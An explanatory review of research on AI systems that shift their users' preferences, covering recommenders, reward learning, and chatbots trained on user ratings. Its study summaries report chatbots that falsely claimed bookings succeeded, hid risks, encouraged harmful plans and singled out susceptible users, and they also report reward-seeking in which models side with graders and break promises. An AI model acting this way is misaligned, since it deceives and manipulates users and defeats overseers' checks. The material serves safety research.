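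Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which retraining fails when the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that convergence is not guaranteed unless all three conditions hold. Retraining may still converge without them, so a developer who can't verify the conditions has learned little about what will happen.

### The lowest error can come from more predictable people

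In the cookery example the stable point is also optimal, because its error is zero. Stable and optimal points can differ when outcomes involve chance. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to clicks.

Suppose a user would click on a video 60% of the time. The app displays videos more prominently when it predicts more clicks, and the true click rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the prediction is above 50%. A prediction of 62.5% is stable because it matches the click rate it produces, 60 + 12.5/5 = 62.5%. But a prediction of 66.7% has the lowest average squared error, 0.2333 compared with 0.2344 for the stable prediction, although it produces a true rate of only 63.3%.

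The exaggerated prediction has lower error overall because it pushes the user's click rate further from 50%, and a more consistent user is easier to predict. This reduces the error by more than getting the rate wrong adds to it. Retraining alone doesn't lead to this solution, since it only fits the model to data produced under the last version. Developers might reach it unintentionally if they gave several versions to separate groups of users, waited for each group to respond, and kept the version with the lowest error.

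Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together when people respond only weakly to the model. So the incentive to make people predictable matters most when the system strongly influences them.

### What developers could learn from their own records

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies a mathematical model with the same form as the cookery example. People's behavior is the sum of a fixed part, which doesn't depend on the predictor, and its current prediction multiplied by a factor. In his example, the fixed part of a video's watch time might reflect its quality, while a high prediction adds to watch time by moving the video to a better position.

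Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to separate the fixed part from the system's effect. The cookery app's figure rose from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5, in steps of 5 and 2.5. Dividing the second step by the first gives the factor, 0.5. Subtracting half of 10 from 15 gives the fixed part, 10. The developers could therefore work out what people would have wanted without the app, even if everybody in the country had used it.

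This works only if nothing else is changing. Suppose the app had no effect on anyone, and a televised baking contest raised the average taste from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5. The app's records would look the same. Hardt acknowledges that when the fixed part or the factor changes over time, the ratio isolates the factor only with further assumptions. Here, an unexposed group would show that the app wasn't the cause, because people who watched the contest but never used the app would also want 17.5 on average.

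The factor can also vary by subject. Suppose people start out wanting 10 cookery videos and 10 true-crime videos, and the factor is 0.5 for cookery and 0.8 for true crime. Retraining settles at 20 cookery videos and 50 true-crime videos. Anyone who saw only the final figures would conclude that people liked true crime two and a half times as much, when the only difference was how strongly exposure affected them.

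Hardt's main result covers cases where a system's influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to converge. Developers can add a penalty for large predictions (regularisation), which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if the factor lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With a factor of 1.2 and δ = 1, successive versions of the cookery app show 5, 8 and 9.8 videos and approach 12.5. If the factor is the same for every subject, the app ends up showing subjects in the same proportions as the fixed part of people's taste, however strong its influence.

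This is a reason to doubt that strong feedback must lead to runaway growth. But the penalty makes the app less accurate, since users who see 12.5 cookery videos want 25. A product manager would probably call that a failure to serve demand, though 15 of those 25 come from the app's own influence. The penalty also doesn't fully correct for unequal factors. With δ = 1, cookery and true crime settle at 6.7 and 8.3, which is much closer to equal than 20 and 50 but still favours the subject where exposure has more effect.

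### Responses that jump, and loops without changed people

A tiny change in a prediction can greatly change a person's outcome if it moves the prediction across a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

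In such cases there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo reuse an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 if it is higher. Repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They solve this by choosing at random among several models. If the system predicts exactly 0.5 on half the days and slightly more on the rest, the outcomes are split evenly between 0 and 1, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on those data.

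They prove that any "no-regret" learning method can find a stable mixture, however people respond. Regret is a learner's extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret method drives average regret towards zero. Many common methods qualify, including gradient descent under suitable conditions. The result helps to explain why retrained systems don't become unstable more often. But the mixture only has to fit the data that people produce, and the proof doesn't depend on whether those people are better or worse off than before.

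A feedback loop can also go wrong when people haven't changed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses language models that developers repeatedly update using comparisons between answers, where the current model affects which answers people compare next. If developers update too aggressively on the model's own answers, the model can swing back and forth when preferences are cyclic, meaning that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When people consistently rank some answers far above others, the model can collapse onto extreme answers. So how steadily a system behaves is poor evidence of whether it is changing its users.

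### A person whose reward function can change

Retraining involves no planning, and any change in users is a side effect of fitting the latest data. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can produce a system that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, and changing the user is one way to get that gain.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her diet, let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

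- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how they judge an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to the new states s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to that step.

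A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state could take, compared with a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person.

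This definition excludes changes in a person's tastes that would have happened anyway. It doesn't depend on intention, so a policy that changes a person by accident counts just as much as one that exploits the change.

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his old self. With the numbers from a mathematically identical example in the same paper, the original Bob rates a step 10 if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he believes them, he rates a step 100 if the system shows him more and −100 if it doesn't.

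Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Doing nothing for H steps scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

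Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. His original self would have scored three steps of this policy at −300.

A stronger objection from the original Bob only lengthens the horizon needed to make conversion worthwhile. If he gave his conversion −1,000 instead of −100, the system would have to look 13 steps ahead. An objection that grew in proportion to the horizon might protect him, but Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then inflate his own scores in return, and the contest between the two would have no end. The result does depend on how satisfied Bob is after conversion. If the converted Bob gave each step only 5, less than the 10 he gives to being left alone, no horizon would make conversion worthwhile.

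Their Theorem 1 generalises this to finite systems without randomness in which a person has two possible reward functions, only a particular action can change the first into the second, and the change is permanent. Let r₀ be the best long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without changing the person, and r₁ an average that it can earn afterwards. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then maximising satisfaction as felt at each moment creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

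The proof works because the loss from reaching the point of change is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. If reaching that point loses 1,000 and each later step gains 1, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he reverts when the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies. The theorem sets no fixed number of steps for "long enough", and for some systems the number needed may exceed any horizon that developers would use.

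The theorem also doesn't imply that the change is bad. Bob's numbers apply equally to Diana, a tired woman whose AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She resents the first nudge and is glad of the later ones. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana, though the two cases are mathematically identical. Satisfaction at each moment is only one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and choosing among them requires a judgement about which of a person's selves should count.

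### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial remedy

If influencing people increases a system's reward only over long periods, developers might try to prevent it by shortening the system's planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of changing the horizon, which can work against each other.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. A system whose training covers only five conversations at a time can't learn to undermine someone's trust in her doctor if that takes twenty. It also can't learn to teach her something that takes twenty conversations to explain.

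The horizon also affects whether the reward gained from influence outweighs the reward lost at first. The recommender can convert Bob in a single step, but the gain doesn't outweigh the loss over a horizon of one or two steps.

The last effect favours longer horizons, because some influence brings a quick gain and a later loss. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets a good response at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting user gives ordinary news 5 and clickbait 8, but after seeing clickbait is disillusioned and gives everything 1. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait. Over five steps, news totals 25, while starting with clickbait totals 8 + 4 = 12.

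Even so, the best five-step plan is to show news four times and then clickbait, for a total of 28, because there is no later step in which to lose the user's trust. A system that makes a new five-step plan at every visit never reaches the last step, so it keeps showing news. Developers therefore need to know whether a system plans towards a fixed end, as well as how far ahead it plans.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also give a system an incentive to encourage addictive habits, which take longer to form. In an artificial example they construct, there is an incentive to influence users at every odd horizon but at no even one. A developer who tests two or three horizons therefore can't safely assume that those in between will behave similarly.

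### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Bob's recommender changes Bob, but the model treats the possible reward functions and their effects as known. Developers of real systems have to learn what people want, and a system that acts while it is still learning may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that a learning process should meet.

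In one example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because reward happens to be easier to earn in banking.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it to discover those facts. Formally, there must be some fixed rule P(R | μ), giving the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

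P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where h is the full history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know on what, asking either one simply reveals the answer. The process is uninfluenceable.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of policy can't change, on average, the reward function it learns. Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent, and each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between "banker" and "doctor". Each career has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask decides the career. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose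 the career by choosing which parent to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow odd behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide its colour, and it will be rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does so, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will reverse the reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An uninfluenceable process would rule this out if the right reward depended only on the coin toss.

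Worse still, a riggable process can lead the learner to choose an action that earns less under every reward function it might learn. An unriggable process prevents this. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career. Under the banker's reward function, asking the mother earns 9 and asking the father earns 10. Under the doctor's, asking the mother earns 0 and asking the father earns 1. Asking the father is better under both. But the child asks the mother, because her answer selects the banker's reward function and yields 9, while the father's selects the doctor's and yields only 1.

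An agent may also avoid asking at all. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward function stayed an even mixture of the reward functions for the two careers. It went straight to the money and got a nominal score of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1.

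If Alice's assistant learns her goals from her later reactions, its learning process is riggable, because soothing her would, on average, lead it to learn a goal that is easier to satisfy. This can happen even if the assistant reads her reactions correctly.

To prevent it, Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from what people would have said if the agent had followed some default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Under this approach, the cookery app would aim for 10 videos, the number people would want if they had never used it.

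The method needs a good estimate of what would have happened under the default policy, and it disregards a change of mind whether the reasons for it are good or bad. If Alice learned something true about nutrition from her assistant, her new wish wouldn't count. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, but they turned to human feedback largely because they couldn't write down what they wanted.

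### What the models assume about people

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when developers deploy it, which rules out lasting habits. If the cookery app went back to showing no cookery, its users would immediately want 10 videos again. If habits were more persistent, developers could still detect the change by comparing users with an unexposed group, but withdrawing the app wouldn't undo it. Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier stability result to people whose behaviour depends on every model they have encountered, so the result can hold without this assumption.

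The original proof of convergence depends most on the assumption that people respond weakly enough to the system. The conclusion that accuracy can hide a change the system caused holds more generally, at any stable point where the system has affected what people want, regardless of how it got there.

Carroll and colleagues' most important assumption is that rewards at different times share a common scale, so that 100 points gained by the converted Bob can make up for 100 lost by the original Bob. They acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute this. Although the assumption is doubtful as an account of what is good for Bob, it describes many systems fairly realistically. A recommender that maximises total clicks, for example, gives each click the same weight whether or not the system has changed the person who made it.

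Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence also requires a meaningful version of doing nothing. A video feed has to show something, so in the clickbait example they treat ordinary news as the default, though they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Because they include beliefs in a person's cognitive state, a user who learns a useful fact from the system may count as influenced. The model therefore distinguishes changes that involve the system from outside changes, but it doesn't distinguish needs the system reveals from needs it induces.

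Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition requires some fact, beyond the agent's control, about which reward function is right. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people often form preferences during interactions, including those with the person or system asking what they prefer. In one experiment it cites, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than when they read about death rates, though the probabilities were identical. If the wording of a question can alter the answer, a system that chooses the wording can influence what it learns.

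Kanwal and Tran propose treating preferences as several layers, from passing wants to goals, identity and values, which change at different speeds. Alice may want chips this evening while still valuing her health. A learning process might then be hard to influence at one layer and easy at another. This layered model is more plausible than a single reward function, but researchers would have to measure every layer, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that measuring a preference can change it.

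People also influence one another, which none of the worked examples allows for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models from evolutionary game theory in which a small number of bots with fixed behaviour can shift the behaviour of a whole population. Such influence makes the unexposed group a less reliable baseline. If people who have never used the cookery app pick up some enthusiasm from friends who have, and want 13 videos instead of 10, the comparison would put the app's effect at 7 instead of 10.

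## Simulations and training experiments with AI systems

In theory, a recommender that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Ordinary training might never find that plan, because learning systems often miss effective strategies. Researchers test this by training real systems on simulated users. They can give these users known preferences and run the same users again without the system, which is impossible with people. But researchers also decide how simulated users behave. If they design users whose tastes shift with exposure, the shift is built in, and the open question is whether the learning system takes advantage of it.

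### Learners that change their own data

A news site can predict clicks more accurately by improving its prediction method or by ending up with more predictable readers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learning program will do the second, using two very small experiments. In both, the program could accept a lower score now for a higher one later, although the researchers intended it to maximise only its present score.

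In one test, the program repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, so a program that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that always defects. The researchers wanted to see the program defect, because defecting is the better choice for a program that counts only the current round.

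In one experiment, learning programs could cooperate by giving up points on one move to score more later. They rarely did so under ordinary training, but often did when population-based training was added. Developers use this method to tune a system's learning settings. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth. Cooperation was especially common when the population was large and the intervals were short. The reward had not changed, but a learner's score at the end of an interval depends partly on its own earlier move, so selection favoured learners that had given up points earlier.

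Some programs cooperated even when selection followed every round, so selection over longer periods wasn't the whole explanation. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can pick up this correlation without a population of programs. Krueger and colleagues set it to give future rewards no weight, and in three of five runs it still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. A system may therefore still act as if future rewards matter after a developer shortens its horizon.

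The researchers next built a toy news recommender. Its simulated readers become more interested in any topic that the recommender puts at the top, and they visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and moved readers' interests further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so apparently a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its readers.

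The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change under either training method, so the finding is the difference between the two methods. The readership also tended to shrink to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Losing the unpredictable readers shifts the average preferences of those who remain, even if no individual reader wants anything different. A real news site would have to follow the same people over time to distinguish this effect from changes the system caused in individual readers' preferences.

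As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step. If a learner gives up points now, the next learner in that environment gets the benefit. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. Context swapping didn't work well in the news recommender. It is meant to remove the system's incentive to change people without rewarding it for keeping them the same. The researchers often prefer this to rewarding sameness, since good arguments also change people's minds.

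### Charging a recommender for changing people

Two years later, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposed measuring how much a recommender shifts its users' preferences and penalizing it for the shift. In its simulation, users' tastes are positions on a circle and start near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopt tastes that the feed makes convenient to have, following a model from economics. The researchers also made users around 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender gains by moving people there.

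In one experiment, researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the long run. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
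|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender drove users into a small part of the circle, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way but less strongly. The long-run recommender scored best when judged by the tastes its users ended up with, but what they chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes.

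The penalty adds the other two scores to the recommender's objective, with equal weight. It made the long-run recommender the best on both scores. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would call a drop of almost 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28) slight.

A company can't look up its users' tastes, so it would have to estimate these scores. The researchers trained a network on 7,500 records of what earlier recommenders offered simulated users and what those users chose. The network estimated a user's present tastes from their record. The researchers combined this estimate with an assumed rule for how tastes lead to choices, and simulated the user's next choice under a new recommender. They then added that choice to the record as if it had happened, and repeated the process.

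This was good enough for training. A long-run recommender that learned only from these predicted users, with the penalty, scored 5.61 by the original tastes of the actual simulated users, compared with −1.24 for one without it. The method was less good at detecting problems. For the unpenalised long-run recommender in the table, the network estimated the score by random-feed tastes at 2.05, but it was actually −1.09. The network still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, but a company that checked only whether the score was positive would have missed the problem.

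The random feed is a debatable stand-in for having no recommender, because it also exposes people to things they would never have looked for. The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find such an incentive, but it can't be used to estimate how many real platforms contain one.

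### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Unlike a recommender, which picks from a list, a chatbot can write whatever works on the person reading it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports experiments that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Another copy of the model usually played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and collected new conversations.

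Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure themselves and gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to report a successful booking. In another setting, users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In conversations modelled on therapy, the chatbot encouraged a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets.

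In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their background, and it behaved normally with everyone else. A developer who read fifty randomly chosen conversations would expect to find one with a susceptible user.

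The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot could also learn without such descriptions. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned even faster when the only clue was the user's favourite colour (red for the susceptible, blue for the rest). When the opening messages contained no clue, it had to rely on how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, who had never rewarded the behaviour.

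One of the two kinds of fix Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those tests had often missed the problem even before this fix. For example, with 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

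The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that looked harmful before each round of training. This helped in several settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Training favoured discouragement because the filter caught false statements much more easily than discouraging ones.

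Most of these users wanted the same things at the end as at the start, even though the paper's title uses the word "manipulation". The susceptible users already liked approval before the conversation began, and the way they rated replies never changed. The researchers call exploiting this liking "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. Meta's chatbot exploited a similar weakness when it learned to say goodbye affectionately. The risky-advice setting comes closest to changing a person, since a hesitant user becomes willing. But the researchers wrote the setting so that anyone who took the risk had a pleasant experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

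The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the behaviour worse. The following April, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

### A hundred agents and one adviser

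*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied a feedback loop across a whole population rather than between a single user and a chatbot. In this loop, an AI learns people's opinions and repeats them back. People then treat its answers as independent evidence, so they partly count their own opinions twice.

In the paper's mathematical model, people make their own noisy measurements of some quantity and also consult the AI. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With n people, everyone eventually reaches the truth if

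n × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the group becomes confident in a false answer. For 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, though they note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. The condition is much harder to meet if the AI averages opinions instead. Each of the 100 people then has a weight of 0.01, so the product is λ₂, and the group becomes confident in a false answer only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

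They also ran the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 agents, each with an opinion on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. It also played an adviser that read all the opinions and combined them into one. The agents believed the adviser was an expert and were instructed how far to trust it. They revised their opinions and consulted it again, for 200 rounds in the paper's most detailed example.

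A stronger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. The agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and this held over eight runs. In the detailed example, they started in two camps and finished close together at about 0.9.

The agents ended up at the extremes, which is odd because an adviser that faithfully summarised a divided group should draw people towards the middle. The language model's own leanings may have contributed. Qiu and colleagues could test this with an adviser that can't see the agents' opinions. If the agents still converged, the feedback loop wouldn't be needed to explain the convergence. Agents may also agree more readily than people do when the same model plays all of them. The hypothesis is about retraining, but Qiu and colleagues didn't retrain a model, since the agents and adviser exchanged opinions as text.

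The adviser would still be hard to check at the end. By the last round, its statement would match almost every agent's opinion, so a survey would find it highly representative.

### Models that side with the grader

In the studies so far, the system only needed to produce whatever scored well. A more capable model may also work out what is scoring it. In reinforcement learning for programming, an automated process called a grader scores the model's work, often by running tests on the code. When the work that scores highest is also what the user wants, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one trying to help the user.

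*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by making the two conflict. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for instance, the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy's code matches the preference its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader over users.

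They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed much less between stages when the documents set two of the other three against each other, so it is unlikely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing documents.

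In a more serious test than the one with quotation marks, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. At an early stage, the model broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who want honesty, and 24% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late-stage model had broken promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, and the model's good behaviour in that condition may have depended on the belief that the grader would reward it.

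The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or mixed on others. The method also had trouble with a model deliberately trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame how they trained that model, which is plausible, but the problem makes the change between stages more trustworthy than any single score. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and finding no effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to expect the effect in every model.

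### How an unrewarded trait can spread

The model o3 came to care about its grader, though nobody rewarded it for doing so. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits that spread without being the target of the reward, using an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.

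Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, and a model writes 100 answers, 50 of them correct. The model's reasoning mentions the grader for 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones, or 40% overall. If training makes correct answers twice as likely relative to incorrect ones, the share with reasoning that mentions the grader rises to (2 × 30 + 10) / (2 × 50 + 50), or about 47%. The share rises even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning, because mentions of the grader were more common with correct answers.

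*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a broader framework for measuring such training pressures. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if a developer divides 1,000 training attempts equally among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 100 attempts. With 500 kinds of task, it can earn reward in only two. In both cases, working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 attempts.

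In the toy model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. This might explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differed, if o3's training was more varied. The result also suggests a problem with the usual advice to train on a wider range of situations so that a model can't rely on narrow tricks.

### From a grader to a person

Programming tests have no preferences for a model to change. A model that puts passing the tests ahead of its users' needs may serve those users badly, but it doesn't change what they want.

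The same tendency would influence people only if the score depended on how people react, as it does with hearts and thumbs. Training would also have to give a reply credit for ratings that come later, after the person has changed. Developers might do this deliberately by rewarding long-term satisfaction, or by accident through a selection step like the one Krueger and colleagues added. Finally, a habit learned from programming would have to carry over to conversation, but Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

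An experiment could join the two lines of research by training two copies of a chatbot on simulated users whose standards drift with what they read. For one copy, researchers would reset every user to their original standards before each rating. Both copies could learn to please users, but only the copy trained without resets could raise its ratings by changing users' standards. If that copy then shifted the standards of new users further than the other copy did, it would have learned from the incentive to change people, as distinct from the incentive to flatter them.

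The result would be more convincing if it held for several kinds of simulated user, including ones who get bored or resent being pushed. Krueger and colleagues found that their results held only while the mix of readers changed faster than individual readers' interests did. Researchers running the simulation would also have to choose how quickly users' standards drift, and the size of any effect would depend on that choice.

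## Randomised experiments with people

Researchers can assign real users to systems at random, though they can't reset them to their original standards between conversations as they can simulated users. Large groups formed this way start out with much the same tastes, and a new law or a cold winter affects them all alike. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the systems caused the difference.

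Random assignment deals with outside change better than any other method. On its own it can't separate the other kinds of change, because one system may also uncover more needs than another or require people to use it differently. To separate them, researchers have to choose what to hold fixed and what to measure.

### Fixed targets and moving criteria

Jahani and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with ten attempts each. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote the person's prompts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran prompts written for one model through the other. About half of the improvement came from the better model, and the other half from people writing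 prompts that suited it.

This was user adaptation, because the researchers had fixed the target, so nobody's goal could change. Prompts were longer with DALL-E 3, and a company that saw only the prompts might have concluded that its users now wanted more elaborate pictures. Automatic prompt rewriting removed more than half of the newer model's advantage.

People who judge AI output at work rarely have a target picture to compare it with. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's answers. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

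Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool around the same process. The tool suggests inputs that a developer's instructions may not cover, asks her to explain what is wrong with the model's response, and generates similar cases for her to label. In a controlled study with 16 people, those using it wrote more specific instructions and built larger sets of test cases than those using a simpler tool.

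This may well be revealed need. A moderator who wants to allow playful banter may discover where she draws the line only when she reads a message that crosses it. But the tool selects which messages she reads, so her line might have ended up elsewhere if she had seen different messages first. Neither study was designed to test for that.

Criteria drift also makes training data inconsistent. Suppose a grader approves 39 answers, notices at the fortieth that the chatbot has been giving medical advice, and starts marking such answers down. A reward model fitted to all her grades would learn from two different standards.

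### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial on longer-term changes in what people want, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the British population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

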